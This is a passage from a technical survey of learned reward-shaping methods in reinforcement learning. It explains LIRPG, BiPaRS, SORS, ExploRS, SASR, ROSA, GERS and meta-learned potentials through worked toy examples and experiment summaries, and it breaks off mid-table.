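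Now suppose that each action leads into a long maze, and the agent has not yet received any task reward in either maze. Every task return in the outer estimate is 0, so the estimated outer gradient is 0 for any η and gives no information about how to improve the bonus. The same would be true in the long corridor until the agent happened to reach the goal. Meanwhile, the agent would be training on an arbitrary signal, because LIRPG starts its reward function from random parameters. A curiosity bonus, by contrast, needs no task reward.

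### What one step of lookahead leaves out

LIRPG differentiates through only one policy update, although η also affects later updates. If the agent in the example takes a second step with the same η, its preference rises to 0.496 and its task return to 0.622. The derivative of this return with respect to η is 0.115 when taken through both updates. LIRPG treats the preference before the second step as a constant, which gives a derivative of only 0.058.

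In this case the omission only halves the gradient. It can be more harmful when exploration lowers the return at first and raises it later, because a one-step derivative includes the early drop but not the later rise. The derivative also leaves out the effect of better data that an agent might collect many updates later.

Zheng and colleagues' 2018 paper tested LIRPG on Atari games and in MuJoCo, a simulator in which agents control the joints of simple robots. Agents with the learned reward did better than agents without it in most of these environments. On Atari, the comparison used 15 games, with five runs of 50 million steps per agent. It favoured LIRPG somewhat, because the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another coefficient and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept the standard settings. They also chose games in which the baseline was known to score well without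 learning too fast. The results are therefore good evidence that a learned reward can speed up learning for an agent that already finds task reward, but they provide little evidence about agents that find none.

### Optimizing the return of a whole lifetime

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues extended the horizon from one update to a lifetime, meaning an agent's entire training over many episodes. At the start of each lifetime, they drew a task from a distribution and gave the agent a new random policy, keeping only the reward function from earlier lifetimes. They trained this function to maximize the lifetime return, the discounted sum of task rewards from the first episode to the last.

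The reward function is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of its earlier inputs. Its inputs cover the agent's whole history, including past episodes, so it can reward the agent for visiting new places and stop doing so once the agent has found the goal. The agent trains on this learned reward alone. Under Bahrpeyma's definition this is reward replacement, not shaping, although the meta-gradient works the same way.

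A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. The method therefore differentiates through only N updates at a time and trains another recurrent network to estimate the task return remaining in that lifetime. An action that lowers the reward in the current episode can still get credit if it raises that estimate.

The experiments used small grid worlds, each designed to require a different kind of knowledge:

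- In Empty Rooms, the agent looks for an invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal and then to return there. ICM and a count-based bonus also encouraged exploration, but they went on doing so after the agent had found the goal.
- In Random ABC, object B is always bad, A is worth between −1 and 1, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in separate episodes and then keep to the better one.
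- Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open any box, and has over 3 billion states. An agent trained on the task reward never learned to open a box, while the learned reward led to near-optimal exploration.
- In another version of the ABC world, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalize the agent's current habit a few episodes before the swap, which made the policy more random and easier to change.

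Random ABC also shows why the objective should cover the agent's whole lifetime. Trying A may end an episode with a negative return, so an outer loop that maximizes the return of each episode penalizes the attempt, even if it provides information that raises return over the rest of the agent's life. In tests that removed one component at a time, the lifetime objective helped in every world except Empty Rooms, and access to the agent's history was crucial in all four.

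Agents with the learned reward had an advantage over those with ICM or count-based bonuses, because the reward function had already been trained on many similar lifetimes. A fairer comparison is with RL², which transfers a trained recurrent policy instead of a reward. RL² did better on the same tasks, since its policy had already learned to move around a grid. The reward function was more useful when the agent changed. It still worked after the researchers reversed the meaning of the movement actions, added diagonal moves, or replaced the learner with Q-learning. The RL² policy did badly with reversed actions and could not be applied directly to a larger set of actions. The learned reward transfers because it depends on how the agent's state changes, not on which action caused the change.

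Shaping is attractive partly because it can help on a single new task. This approach loses that advantage because it needs related tasks in which agents sometimes find reward. The 2020 experiments used only grid worlds.

### Correcting a designer's reward

Sometimes a designer already has a shaping reward but doubts whether it is any good. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the designer's function f and learn only how much weight to give it in each situation:

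shaped reward = R(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

The outer loop trains the weight function z to maximize task return. In the two-action example, suppose a designer mistakenly assigns a shaping reward of f = 1 to action B. With z = 1, both actions give a total reward of 1, and the inner step leaves the policy at 50/50. The updated preference for A is 0.25(1 − z), so at z = 1 task return falls by 0.0625 per unit increase in z, and the outer loop lowers z. If z falls below 0, the mistaken bonus becomes a penalty for B, which helps the agent.

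Their method, BiPaRS, has three versions, which differ in how they approximate the effect of z on the policy. In the table, n is the number of policy parameters, m the number of parameters in z, and N the number of samples in a batch.

| Version | How it computes the effect of z on the policy | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping (EM) | Gives z to the policy as an extra input and differentiates with respect to that input | m |
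| Meta-gradient learning (MGL) | Differentiates through one policy update, as LIRPG does | N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient learning (IMGL) | Also carries forward the derivative from all earlier updates | Nn³ |

IMGL's computation grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters, n, because it uses second derivatives of the policy. With only 1,000 parameters, n³ is a billion. Hu and colleagues suggest approximating the second derivatives, leaving them out, or using a small policy.

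They tested all three on cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, but an untrained agent finds it easily. The helpful shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. With two discrete actions, PPO alone kept the pole up for about 170 steps. Adding this shaping reward raised that to almost 200, whether or not the system learned the weights.

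The learned weights mattered when the researchers reversed the shaping reward so that it penalized useful pushes. Agents that simply added this reversed reward to the task reward did badly throughout training. With continuous actions, MGL and IMGL ended near 180 steps, about the same as PPO without shaping, while EM reached 130. The average learned weights became negative, which correctly turned the penalties for useful pushes back into rewards.

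A reversed reward is a fairly easy test, however, because only its sign is wrong. Learning a single weight for all states was enough to correct it, and was faster than BiPaRS. When f was helpful with the pole leaning one way and harmful with it leaning the other, the single weight did worse and BiPaRS did best. In the most demanding test, f was random between −1 and 1. BiPaRS again beat the other ways of using f, but learning to ignore a bad reward takes time and data, and with discrete actions it reached only 150 steps, below the 170 of PPO with no shaping.

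The designer's f also limits what z can do, because wherever f is 0 the shaping reward is 0 for every weight. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, allow for a more flexible combination. One form they suggest is

learned reward = g(s, a) + c₁ · R(s, a) + c₂ · f(s, a)

where g is a learned function and c₁ and c₂ are learned numbers. If f leads to bad policies, the outer loop can set c₂ to 0, and g can supply reward where f has none. This also replaces the fixed R + F with a reward in which even the weight of the task reward can change. Only the outer objective still uses R as the designer defined it.

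Gupta and colleagues chose this approach over potential-based shaping partly because adding a potential doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update. The shaping terms add up to the same total whichever action the agent takes. This parallels the 2003 result that a potential only changes the values Q-learning starts from. A potential can increase the variance of the policy-gradient updates, though one close to the true values should reduce it.

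### Differentiating a finished policy

Behaviour alignment assumes that the inner learner has converged for the current reward, and computes the outer derivative at that point. At a maximum the inner gradient is zero, and it must remain zero when θ changes slightly. If M is the derivative of the inner gradient with respect to θ, and H its derivative with respect to w, then

M + H · dw*/dθ = 0, so dw*/dθ = −H⁻¹M

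This is an implicit gradient. It does not depend on the learner's path, so a method need not store or differentiate the individual updates. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective. For a policy with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so in practice a method must approximate its inverse.

There is also a conceptual difficulty, because the outer loop evaluates only the finished policy. In the two-action example, a fully trained agent chooses A as long as η is above −1. Its task return is 1 for all such values, so the derivative with respect to η is 0. A bonus that speeds up learning tenfold therefore gives the same task return as no bonus.

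Gupta and colleagues deal with this by letting the outer loop also choose the learner's discount factor. The outer objective becomes task return minus a penalty proportional to the discount factor. A low discount factor makes the learner short-sighted, so it can do well only if the reward immediately distinguishes good actions from bad ones. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 per right step would do very well under this objective, since the agent reaches the goal even with a discount factor of 0. A reward of −1 on every step before the goal would do badly because, although it is dense, it gives a short-sighted agent no reason to step right instead of left.

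Their paper reports high task performance on problems from small ones to high-dimensional control, even with misleading auxiliary rewards. However, the method assumes that the inner learner converges. They say suitable step sizes and regularizers can usually satisfy this assumption, but deep reinforcement learning often stops well short of convergence.

### Bias in sampled meta-gradients

The derivations above use expected gradients, but an agent has to estimate them from samples. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) identified two reasons why the sampled meta-gradient can be biased.

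One reason is that the inner update is noisy and the slope of task return is not linear in the agent's preference. Suppose the agent samples a single action in the first update of the example, with η = 0. Its preference becomes 0.5 if it samples A and stays at 0 if it samples B. The average is 0.25, the same as for the expected update. But the slope of task return is 0.235 at a preference of 0.5 and 0.25 at 0, which average to 0.2425, while the slope at 0.25 is 0.2461. The outer loop therefore uses a slope that is 1.5% too low on average. Liu and colleagues call this compositional bias. Their upper bound on it grows with the step size, the noise and the number of inner updates. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

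The other source of bias appears only when the derivative covers several inner updates. Take the second update in the example again. The effect of η on the preference after two updates is

0.25 × (1 + H) + 0.246 = 0.488

where 0.25 is its effect through the first update, 0.246 its direct effect on the second, and H = −0.031 is the second derivative of the inner objective at that point. Standard software estimates H by differentiating the code for the sampled update. That treats the sampled actions as given, although a different preference would have made the agent sample different ones. In the example, this gives H = −0.138 on average, and the derivative of task return comes out at 0.109 instead of 0.115.

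A 5% error in one factor does little harm, but the formula for K updates multiplies K − 1 such factors together. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on LIRPG in small random environments where they could compute the exact gradient. With one inner update, the standard estimate correlated with the exact gradient about as well as a corrected estimate did. With five updates, the standard estimate's correlation fell to a low level, while the corrected estimate's remained fairly high. LIRPG's one-step lookahead therefore avoids this bias, despite what it omits.

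The same paper tests a related method, which tunes the discount factor instead of a reward, on eight Atari games. With three inner updates, correcting the second derivatives substantially improved the scores. Without the correction, the method could score lower than a plain learner with no meta-gradient. A longer lookahead therefore does not guarantee a better signal, and it uses more memory and computation. Outer loops that avoid this derivative also avoid both biases.

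### Replacing second derivatives with a second policy

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, train two policies side by side to estimate, without a Hessian, how the reward affects a trained policy. When the method is applied to shaping, the first policy maximizes the shaped return, and the second maximizes the shaped return plus a small multiple u of the task return. The outer loop then raises the shaping reward for behaviour that is more common in the second policy and lowers it for behaviour that is more common in the first.

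The two-action example needs one addition, because without it both policies would end up always choosing A. The method adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the inner objective, with weight τ. For τ = 1 and η = 0, the best policy has a preference of 1 and chooses A with probability 0.7311. With u = 0.1, the other policy has a preference of 1.1 and chooses A with probability 0.7503. Dividing the difference by u gives

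(0.7503 − 0.7311) / 0.1 ≈ 0.192

The exact derivative of task return with respect to η is 0.197. The estimate approaches this value as u shrinks, and the calculation involved no second derivatives.

Earlier methods used this trick too, but they trained the inner policies to a chosen precision before each outer update. Zeng and colleagues update everything in one loop, with smaller steps for the reward than for the policies. They also gradually reduce τ and u so that the method approaches a solution of the original problem, which has no entropy bonus. They describe it as the first algorithm with a proof of convergence for that problem.

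To guarantee that the squared size of the outer gradient falls to a target ε, the algorithm needs a number of samples that grows as ε⁻³ when τ stays fixed and as ε⁻¹⁰ when τ declines to zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving ε multiplies that number by 8 in the first case and by 1,024 in the second. These are upper bounds, and a real task may need far fewer samples. The proof also assumes a finite set of states, sufficient exploration and an invertible Hessian, even though the algorithm never computes a Hessian. It guarantees convergence only to a point where the outer gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward function.

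In experiments, the algorithm found better solutions than comparable methods when placing a goal in a 10 × 10 grid and when training a small language model to write positive tweets. Neither experiment involved learning a shaping reward for a sparse task, where the method has no special advantage. Until the agent finds some task reward, both policies train on the same signal, so any difference between them is sampling noise, and dividing by a small u magnifies it.

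## Training the shaping reward without differentiating through the learner

A meta-gradient requires a policy update that the outer loop can differentiate, so LIRPG works only with policy-gradient learners. The meta-gradient is also zero while every task return is zero. Other methods train the shaping reward from recorded behaviour or final scores, without differentiating through the learner's update. They work with more kinds of learner, but several still learn nothing useful until the agent finds some reward.

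### Ranking the agent's own attempts

An agent can rank its past attempts by task return even when it cannot tell which steps made the difference. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, use such rankings to train a dense reward, one that gives feedback on every step. Their method, SORS, repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its trajectories, meaning the sequence of states and actions in each attempt.
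2. At regular intervals, SORS draws pairs of stored trajectories and compares their task returns.
3. It trains a network r_θ to give the better trajectory in each pair the higher learned return.
4. The agent continues training on r_θ, which replaces the task reward.

If τ₁ has the higher task return, the loss for the pair is

−log [ exp(Ĝ(τ₁)) / (exp(Ĝ(τ₁)) + exp(Ĝ(τ₂))) ]

where Ĝ is the discounted return under r_θ. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct ranking. Researchers use the same loss to learn rewards from people's preferences, but here the task reward does the ranking.

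In the corridor, suppose two attempts start in state 2 and last two steps. The agent steps right twice in τ₁ and reaches the goal. In τ₂ it steps left and then right, and ends where it began. Let r_θ be a table of zeros and γ = 0.9. The probability of the correct ranking is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. One gradient step of size 1 changes the table to:

| Step | Trajectory | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
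| Right from 2 | τ₁ | 0.5 |
| Right from 3 | τ₁ | 0.45 |
| Left from 2 | τ₂ | −0.5 |
| Right from 1 | τ₂ | −0.45 |

The learned returns are 0.905 and −0.905, so the probability rises to 0.86 and the loss falls to 0.15. The agent now gets feedback before it reaches the goal. However, stepping right from state 1 has a negative reward, even though it is the correct action, because it occurred in a failed attempt. To correct this, SORS needs other pairs with successful attempts that pass through state 1.

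If every stored attempt has failed, all the task returns are 0, and the published loss labels the second trajectory in each pair as the winner. When SORS draws pairs in random order, these labels cancel out, and the loss is lowest when all trajectories have the same learned return. SORS therefore has no useful signal before the first success.

Memarian and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order and the environment is deterministic. The result doesn't hold in stochastic environments, where an agent must weigh returns by their probabilities. Suppose a safe action always returns 0.5, and a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The safe action is better because the gamble returns only 0.4 on average. A learned reward that changes the 0.5 to 0.1 preserves the order of the three outcomes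 but makes the gamble better.

The experiments tested SORS on six simulated robots in MuJoCo. The environment added up the usual dense reward and gave the total every 20 steps. The base learner was SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and each run lasted a million steps. Over five random seeds, SORS learned faster than SAC with the delayed reward on all six tasks. It also learned about as fast as SAC with the original dense reward on every task except HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer it found a better policy.

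This experiment tests how well SORS handles delay, but it hardly tests exploration. A robot that moves slightly further earns a slightly higher return from its first attempt, so SORS has differences to rank from the start. The same applies to the experiments in *Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Minoshima and Arai, 2026), whose method has a similar loop but adds the learned reward to the task reward. The paper compares it on MuJoCo with PPO, ICM, RND, self-imitation learning (which repeats the agent's best past behaviour) and randomized return decomposition (which spreads an episode's return over its steps). With rewards delayed by 20 steps, the method learned faster and matched or beat the baselines' final performance on most tasks. When the whole reward came at the end of the episode, it reliably learned policies with high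 returns, while the baselines tended to settle on policies with low returns. Even then, the final reward was a graded score, so returns still differed between episodes, as they would not if the only reward were for a goal the agent never reached.

### Getting to the first reward

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, argue that both LIRPG and SORS can fail for this reason: neither has a component that makes the agent explore. Their own method, ExploRS, trains the agent on the sum of three terms:

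R(s, a) + F_φ(s, a) + B(s′)

F_φ is a learned reward with parameters φ, and B is a bonus for rarely visited states. If n is the number of visits to s′ or to states that the designer groups with it, then

B(s′) = λ / √((λ/B_max)² + n)

With λ = B_max = 1, the bonus is 1 for a new state, 0.5 for a state with 3 visits, and 0.1 for a state with 99 visits.

To train F_φ, Devidze and colleagues start from a meta-gradient but derive it for a very simple imaginary learner, which has a table of action preferences and looks only one step ahead. All derivatives of the real policy then drop out. After taking action a in state s, ExploRS changes φ in proportion to

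π(a | s) · (G − V(s)) · ∇_φ [F_φ(s, a) − average of F_φ(s, b) over the policy's actions b]

Here G is the task return that followed the action, and V(s) is the estimated average task return from that state. If the action did better than average, the rule raises its learned reward relative to those of other actions. The rule needs only recorded trajectories and the policy's action probabilities, so it also works with Q-learning. However, it may be a poor approximation for a learner unlike the imaginary one. It also stops working when every return is 0, but B keeps the agent exploring in the meantime.

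Their theorem compares the two components on a chain with n₁ states to the right of the start and n₂ to the left. Only a step off the right-hand end earns a reward. Their chain experiments used n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, for which the theorem gives:

| Shaping | Steps to learn an optimal policy | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
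| Bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The bonus leads the agent to its first success, and the learned reward then makes better use of that success. But the exponential figures come from the simplified learner in the proof, not from the chain itself. An agent that chose directions at random and restarted whenever it left the chain would take an average of 21 × 62 = 1,302 steps to first collect the reward. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the two components complement each other than of how much time they save.

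Devidze and colleagues tested ExploRS on a chain, a grid of four rooms, and a line where the agent must pick up the correct key out of ten before going to the goal. Each task also had a version with a distractor that gave a reward of 0.01, compared with 1 at the goal. Agents learned better with ExploRS than with no shaping, either of its components alone, or variants of SORS and LIRPG. On the chain, this held for both Q-learning and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In the key task with distractors, the SORS variant, the LIRPG variant and the learned reward alone all did worse than no shaping.

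A ranking is especially vulnerable to small distracting rewards, because it treats a return of 0.01 against 0 the same as a return of 1 against 0. Until the agent finds the real goal, SORS trains its reward as if the distractor were the goal. The experiments do not settle how the original SORS and LIRPG compare with ExploRS, because they tested modified versions of both. The SORS variant added its learned reward to the task reward instead of replacing the task reward, and the LIRPG variant did not compute meta-gradients. All the tasks were also small, and Devidze and colleagues leave more complex environments to future work.

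### Counting successes

The method of Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, gets exploration and guidance from the same numbers. SASR keeps two stores of past states, one for successful trajectories and one for failures. Let N_S and N_F be the number of times a state appears in each. SASR draws a random success rate

r ~ Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1)

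rescales it to a range chosen by the designer, and adds it to the task reward with weight λ. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. It covers the whole range from 0 to 1 evenly when there are no data and becomes narrower as the counts grow. With invented counts:

| State | N_S | N_F | Average r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
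| Visited in 8 failures | 0 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Often on the way to the goal | 30 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Before the first success, familiar states have only failures, so r is higher on average in new states and works as a novelty bonus. After some successes, r is highest in the states that lead to the goal. SASR has a useful signal even while every task return is zero, without training a network to produce it.

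In a continuous space, an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. SASR therefore also counts nearby states, each with weight exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and h is a width the designer sets. SASR uses a random approximation of these weights to speed up the calculation.

The paper's formula and pseudocode seem to differ in the next step. The formula averages the weights over each store and multiplies the result by the total number of states seen. If one store held 10 copies of a state and the other 990, the formula would give 1,000 for both counts and estimate the success rate at 50% instead of 1%. The pseudocode does not average the weights and would recover the counts of 10 and 990. An implementation of the formula would overrate states that are common in a small number of successes.

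SASR also needs a definition of success. If a task has no clear end goal, the method cuts trajectories into segments and counts a segment as successful if it earns a positive reward within a preset number of steps. Ma and colleagues report that SASR learns faster and more stably than their baselines on tasks with extremely sparse rewards.

### A second agent that sets the reward

The shaping reward can also come from a second agent trained by reinforcement learning. Because this agent can improve its choices by trial and error, it needs no derivative of the policy's update. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* (Ma, Sima and colleagues, 2024) presents ReLara, in which a policy agent learns the task and a reward agent outputs an auxiliary reward as its action. This reward is meant to carry information about the future, so that the policy agent gets useful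 feedback before the task gives any reward. The paper reports that ReLara improves sample efficiency and makes convergence more stable, without hand-written functions or expert knowledge.

ROSA gives the second agent a more specific job. Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, describe a game between a Controller, which acts in the environment, and a Shaper, which decides where to add rewards. When the Shaper switches shaping on, it chooses a number b_t, and the Controller receives

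R + b_t − b_{t−1}/γ

When shaping is off, the Controller receives only R. After each step with shaping on, shaping switches off with a fixed probability.

The shaping rewards cancel over time, much as they do with a potential. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the Shaper chooses 0, 1 and 0. The Controller receives shaping rewards of 0, 1 and −1.11, and their discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Mguni and colleagues adapt the 1999 proof to argue that this cancellation leaves the Controller's optimal policy unchanged. A later section covers what such guarantees require when the shaping signal changes during training.

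The Shaper's own reward is the Controller's reward plus a novelty bonus, minus a penalty each time it switches shaping on. Since the shaping rewards cancel, the Shaper is in effect maximizing task return and novelty while using as few switches as possible. Unlike in ExploRS, where the bonus goes directly to the policy, the Controller never receives the novelty bonus itself.

Mguni and colleagues compared ROSA with PPO, ICM, RND, LIRPG and, where a hand-written shaping reward was available, BiPaRS. One maze had an easily reached goal with a reward of 0.5 and a harder one with a reward of 1. ROSA learned to place shaping rewards on the path to the better goal, and the Controller switched to that goal during training. In another maze with a large empty area, RND rewarded exploring that area, while ROSA learned to ignore it. ROSA also clearly beat the best baseline on a sparse-reward version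 of cartpole and on the Atari game Gravitar, and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario.

Some of that advantage comes from the novelty bonus. In a 25 × 25 grid, ROSA did best with RND as the Shaper's bonus and less well with a simple visit count. It still beat PPO without any bonus, so part of the advantage comes from the Shaper itself. The switching cost needs tuning for each environment. In the grid, ROSA worked well with costs between about 0.01 and 0.1, and less well outside that range.

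### Treating the learner as a black box

The most direct approach is to try several rewards and see which one trains the best agent. In the earlier two-action example, where action A earns 1 and B earns 0, a bonus of 0.2 for A gives a task return of 0.5744 after one policy update, and a bonus of −0.2 gives 0.5498. Dividing the difference in return by the difference in bonus, 0.4, gives a slope of 0.0615, the same as the meta-gradient.

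The outer loop's signal is noisy because each episode returns only 0 or 1. It would need about 3,250 episodes with each bonus before the difference in average return was twice its standard error. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) acknowledge in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* that meta-gradients can provide a less noisy signal. But the black-box approach needs no second derivatives, and its outer update does not become more complicated when the inner learner does.

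Their reward function is a recurrent network that observes the agent's whole history, like the lifetime reward function of Zheng and colleagues, but it samples a reward at each step. They treat each sampled reward as an action and train the network with PPO to increase the task return over the agent's lifetime, so rewards that tended to precede high task returns become more likely. The agent's policy is also trained with PPO, but only on the network's rewards.

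The tasks came from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm manipulates objects. For each of three tasks (reaching a position, closing a door and pressing a button), the researchers trained the reward network on 50 variations and tested it on another 50. Each test trained a new random policy for 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, while the reward network received only sparse rewards. The new policies succeeded more often than policies trained directly on the designers' dense reward, while policies trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. The new policies succeeded about as often on the new variations as on the training ones.

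The comparison covers only the very beginning of learning, since 4,000 steps allow just two PPO updates. It also doesn't count the training of the reward network, which used 30 lifetimes for each outer update. The outer objective used the designers' dense rewards, so the method still depended on an informative task return during meta-training. A reward learned on ten kinds of task still helped somewhat on five others, but success was much lower than on the training tasks.

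Evolutionary search makes do with even less information. In Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the outer loop sees only one score for each trained policy. Their method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of the state and action variables to the task reward, and searches for the weights with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm. Each generation has four steps:

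1. CMA-ES draws 60 sets of weights from a probability distribution.
2. PPO trains a copy of the current policy with each set, for 81,920 steps.
3. Each resulting policy gets a score, its average unshaped return in 25 validation environments.
4. CMA-ES shifts its distribution towards the better weights, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next generation.

The aim was to find a reward that makes policies generalize, not one that speeds up learning. The agents trained in one MuJoCo environment with normal physics. The validation environments scaled two physical quantities, such as mass and friction, by factors between 0.1 and 3. Another 100 environments from the same range were held back for the final test. Usaratniwart and colleagues compared GERS with PPO trained in the normal environment and with domain randomization, which trained PPO directly on the normal environment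 and all 25 validation environments. The average test returns over five trials were:

| Task | PPO | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS scored higher than PPO on every task, although on Ant the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of PPO's scores. The results do not show how much of the gain came from the reward, because GERS repeatedly kept the best of 60 policies, and this selection could have raised the scores even if the reward had never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the search with a fixed reward.

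The search also requires much more training, about 490 million PPO steps for a full run of 100 generations, compared with 30 million for the PPO baseline and 50 million for domain randomization. All four tasks had dense rewards, so the experiment did not test sparse ones.

### Adding to the task reward or replacing it

These methods also differ in whether the policy still trains on the task reward:

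| Method | What trains or sets the learned reward | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| SORS | Ranking of past trajectories | Learned reward only |
| Minoshima and Arai | Ranking of past trajectories | Task reward + learned reward |
| ExploRS | Task returns of past actions | Task reward + learned reward + novelty bonus |
| SASR | Counts of successes and failures | Task reward + sampled success rate |
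| ReLara | A second reinforcement learner | Task reward + auxiliary reward |
| ROSA | Task return, novelty and switching cost | Task reward + switched shaping reward |
| Black-box meta-learning | Lifetime returns on training tasks | Learned reward only |
| GERS | Scores in validation environments | Task reward + weighted sum |

Memarian and colleagues considered using their learned reward as a potential, which would have preserved the optimal policy. They decided against it because potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting the agent's initial values, so its effect can fade as the agent learns. Replacing the environment's reward with the learned one gives the learned reward a lasting influence, but any error in it then distorts the policy until the outer loop corrects the error.

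When the learned reward is added to the task reward, the agent still receives the task reward, but the learned reward can outweigh it. In the SASR example, if the success rate enters the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that hovers near the goal collects an average of 0.74λ per step. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 74λ, which exceeds a goal reward of 1 if λ is above about 0.014. SASR partly corrects this by counting episodes that end without reaching the goal as failures, which lowers the success rate of the states where the agent hovered and so shrinks the bonus there. However, this happens only after the agent has spent those episodes collecting the bonus.

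## Learning a potential function across tasks or from the agent's own estimates

A learned reward can outweigh the task reward because nothing restricts its form. Some methods therefore learn a potential function Φ and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward. As long as Φ stays fixed, errors in it can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

Suppose a system learns the corridor's values in reverse, with potentials of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for states 0 to 3, and 0 at the end. An agent in state 2 gets a shaping reward of 0 for stepping left and −0.154 for stepping right, so at first it will tend to go the wrong way. But walking straight to the goal is worth 0.09 in total and staying at the left end forever is worth −0.81, a difference of 0.9, the same as without shaping. A freely learned bonus with a similar mistake, such as 0.15 for every step to the left, would be worth 1.5, more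 than the goal itself, to an agent that pushed against the left wall forever.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the speed of learning still depends on Φ. An agent with a fixed budget of steps may use them all before it recovers from a bad potential.

### A potential learned from many tasks

The optimal value function V* is a natural potential, but an agent facing a new task doesn't know it. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) estimate it from experience of similar tasks. They assume a distribution of tasks, such as balancing poles of different lengths or crossing mazes with different maps. The tasks share a state space and discount factor, but the actions, their effects and the rewards may differ.

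Zou and colleagues treat V* as the ideal potential for any one task, because each mistake then brings an immediate negative reward on average. They call it optimal for credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward, but their proof does not compare V* with all other shaping functions.

Since V* differs between tasks, they train one network, the prior Φ(s; θ), to be close to all of the value functions on average:

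minimize over θ: the average over tasks i of (Φ(s; θ) − V*ᵢ(s))²

How useful this average is depends on what the state includes. Suppose the corridor's goal is at the right end in half of the tasks and at the left end in the other half, and the state is only the agent's position. The best prior is then 0.905 in state 1, 0.9 in state 2 and 0.905 in state 3, which is almost flat and gives no useful guidance. If the state also includes the goal's position, the network can learn a different slope for each case. In Zou and colleagues' mazes, the state is a picture of the whole map, including the goal.

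The system cannot compute V* directly, so it learns V* through Q-learning. The network has one output V(s) and another output A(s, a) for each action, and combines them as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − max_b A(s, b)

For the best action the last two terms cancel, so V(s) equals the highest Q-value and approaches V*(s) as Q improves. V is the potential. Each round of meta-training has three steps:

1. Draw several tasks and collect experience in each, using the current network with some random actions.
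2. For each task, take one Q-learning step from the shared weights θ, which gives task-specific weights φᵢ.
3. Change θ to reduce the average squared difference between the Q-values under θ and those under φᵢ.

The third step differentiates through the second, much as LIRPG differentiates through a policy update. However, the outer loop here optimizes the accuracy of the values instead of the task return.

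### Using the prior on a new task

The simplest option is to keep V_θ fixed and use it as the potential that shapes a new learner's rewards. This learner can use any algorithm and any set of actions, because the potential depends only on the state.

If the new task has the same actions as the training tasks, the agent can also copy the whole network and adapt it by alternating between two updates. The first trains A by Q-learning on the shaped reward, with the current V as the potential. The second moves V(s) towards V(s) + max_a A(s, a). In the corridor, suppose V starts at 0.7 in state 2, where the true value is 0.9. The best action's value in the shaped task is then 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Once A has learned this, the new target for V is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, the true value.

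Zou and colleagues prove that these updates target the right policy and potential. Substituting V + A for Q turns the error in the first update into the ordinary Q-learning error on the unshaped task. The proof for the second update assumes that A has finished learning for the current V, but in practice Zou and colleagues alternate single steps of the two updates. If V jumped to 0.9 while A was still 0.2, their sum would be 1.1 until further training brought A down.

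### Results on new poles and mazes

The first experiments used cartpole with pole lengths drawn evenly between 0.25 and 5. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 200. Meta-training took 500 rounds of 10 tasks, and the tests used 40 new poles and five random seeds:

| Test on new poles | With the learned potential | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
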